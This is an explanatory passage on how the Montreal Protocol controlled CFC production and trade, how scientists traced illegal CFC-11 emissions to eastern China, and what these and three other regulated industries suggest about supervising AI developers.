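Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They did not try to regulate every refrigerator. Most CFCs eventually leak into the air, even if it takes decades, so the amount that factories make is a good guide to the amount that will reach the ozone layer. The treaty therefore limits each country's production and also its consumption, which it defines as:

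consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100,000 tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical, imports 10,000 and exports 30,000 consumes 80,000. Officials can calculate this from factory and port records without surveying users. Countries add up amounts of different chemicals by multiplying the weight of each by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 counting as 1 and the fire-extinguishing chemical halon 1301 as 10. AI researchers similarly use H100-equivalents to add up different chips.

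The treaty needed limits on both production and consumption. With a limit on production alone, the existing exporters would have controlled a shrinking supply, and countries with no factories would have had no obligations. If the treaty had limited only consumption, factories could have kept making CFCs for export, because exports don't count towards a country's consumption. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join, and every country eventually did.

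In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) implemented the limits by giving producers and importers tradable allowances based on their 1986 business. Producers needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram they made, while importers needed only a consumption allowance for each kilogram they imported. The EPA reduced the number of allowances each time the national limit fell, and rising prices led users to find substitutes. According to the EPA, about four people could run this system, while regulating thousands of users directly would have taken 33. This is probably the best evidence from the four industries that controlling a few suppliers can cost less than controlling many users. In 2020, Congress chose the same design for hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs and that warm the climate.

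Developed countries largely stopped making CFCs by 1996, and developing countries were due to stop by 2010. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States in the mid-1990s, when developing countries could still make CFCs legally and American drivers still needed them for car air conditioners. A larger breach of the ban came later, when no country was reporting significant CFC production.

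Scientists at remote stations measure CFC-11 in the air. The chemical breaks down slowly, at a known rate, so they can calculate global emissions from how fast its concentration falls. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The most likely explanation was about 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions. The pattern of the measurements suggested that these came from eastern Asia, but the team could not identify a country.

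Two closer stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, narrowed the search. CFC-11 levels there jumped when the wind had passed over polluting areas. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used weather models to trace the air to its origin and calculated which pattern of emissions best matched the jumps. In May 2019 the team reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most other regions well enough to locate the rest of it.

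The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to Chinese foam makers, many of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed some illegal producers. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and global emissions had also fallen sharply.

None of this appeared in the treaty's reports because the new producers weren't on anyone's list. CFC-11 is fairly easy to make, so once the large chemical companies had stopped, small factories could supply the remaining demand. Better algorithms and cheaper chips could similarly let unlisted firms train AI models that once needed a leading developer's budget. But CFC-11 reaches the air wherever someone uses it, while a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it secret releases nothing that distinguishes the training run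 from other work.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Reactors (US) | Large airliners | Global banks | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms or sites | 55 plants | 2 dominant makers | 29 listed banks | 5 US producers in the 1980s |
| How officials identify them | Licence for each plant | Certificate for each type | Yearly score | Production and trade records |
| What officials see | Plant, records and fuel | Design documents, partly through the firm's own staff | Accounts and internal records | Tonnes made and traded, plus air measurements |
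| Staff | About 3 inspectors' time per plant (2025) | 47 in the FAA's Boeing office (2021) | About 65 from one agency at JPMorgan (2012) | About 4 for the US allowance system |
| What went wrong | Corrosion at Davis-Besse | 737 MAX crashes | Failures just below the list, and one on it | Unreported factories in China |
| Where the likeness to AI ends | Designs change slowly | Regulators can ground every aircraft | Capital gives a measure of safety | Emissions show up in the air |

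Supervisors did best when they had a source of information that the firms didn't control. Air measurements exposed factories that official reports had missed, and NRC inspectors can count fuel assemblies themselves. The FAA had 47 people overseeing Boeing, far more than the NRC has inspectors at any plant, yet it relied on Boeing to explain MCAS. For AI, this favours records from cloud providers and independent tests of models over longer reports from developers.

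Some of the worst surprises came from firms outside the group that officials watched most closely. Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the FSB's list, and the Chinese CFC factories were on no list. In both cases, lighter but broader monitoring detected the problems, although bank supervisors were slow to act on what they found. A regulator that concentrates on five AI developers would need similar monitoring for the rest, such as routine testing of new open-weight models.

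A short list also makes thorough supervision affordable, but governments may still not pay for it. Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks ten years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the NRC is cutting inspections after 25 good years. An AI agency that prevented disasters would face the same argument that it was no longer needed.

None of the four industries makes a product that anyone can copy. A thief who steals a reactor design still needs a site, fuel and years of construction, while a stolen AI model is ready to run. CFCs are the closest comparison to AI models, because nobody could collect what had already gone into millions of refrigerators, and governments had to act before the chemicals left the factory. But refrigerators leak and wear out, so users needed new supplies, and demand fell as production stopped, whereas a downloaded model never runs out. An AI regulator therefore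 has to find a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model or a thief takes it, since shutting off the source afterwards would not reduce the number of copies.
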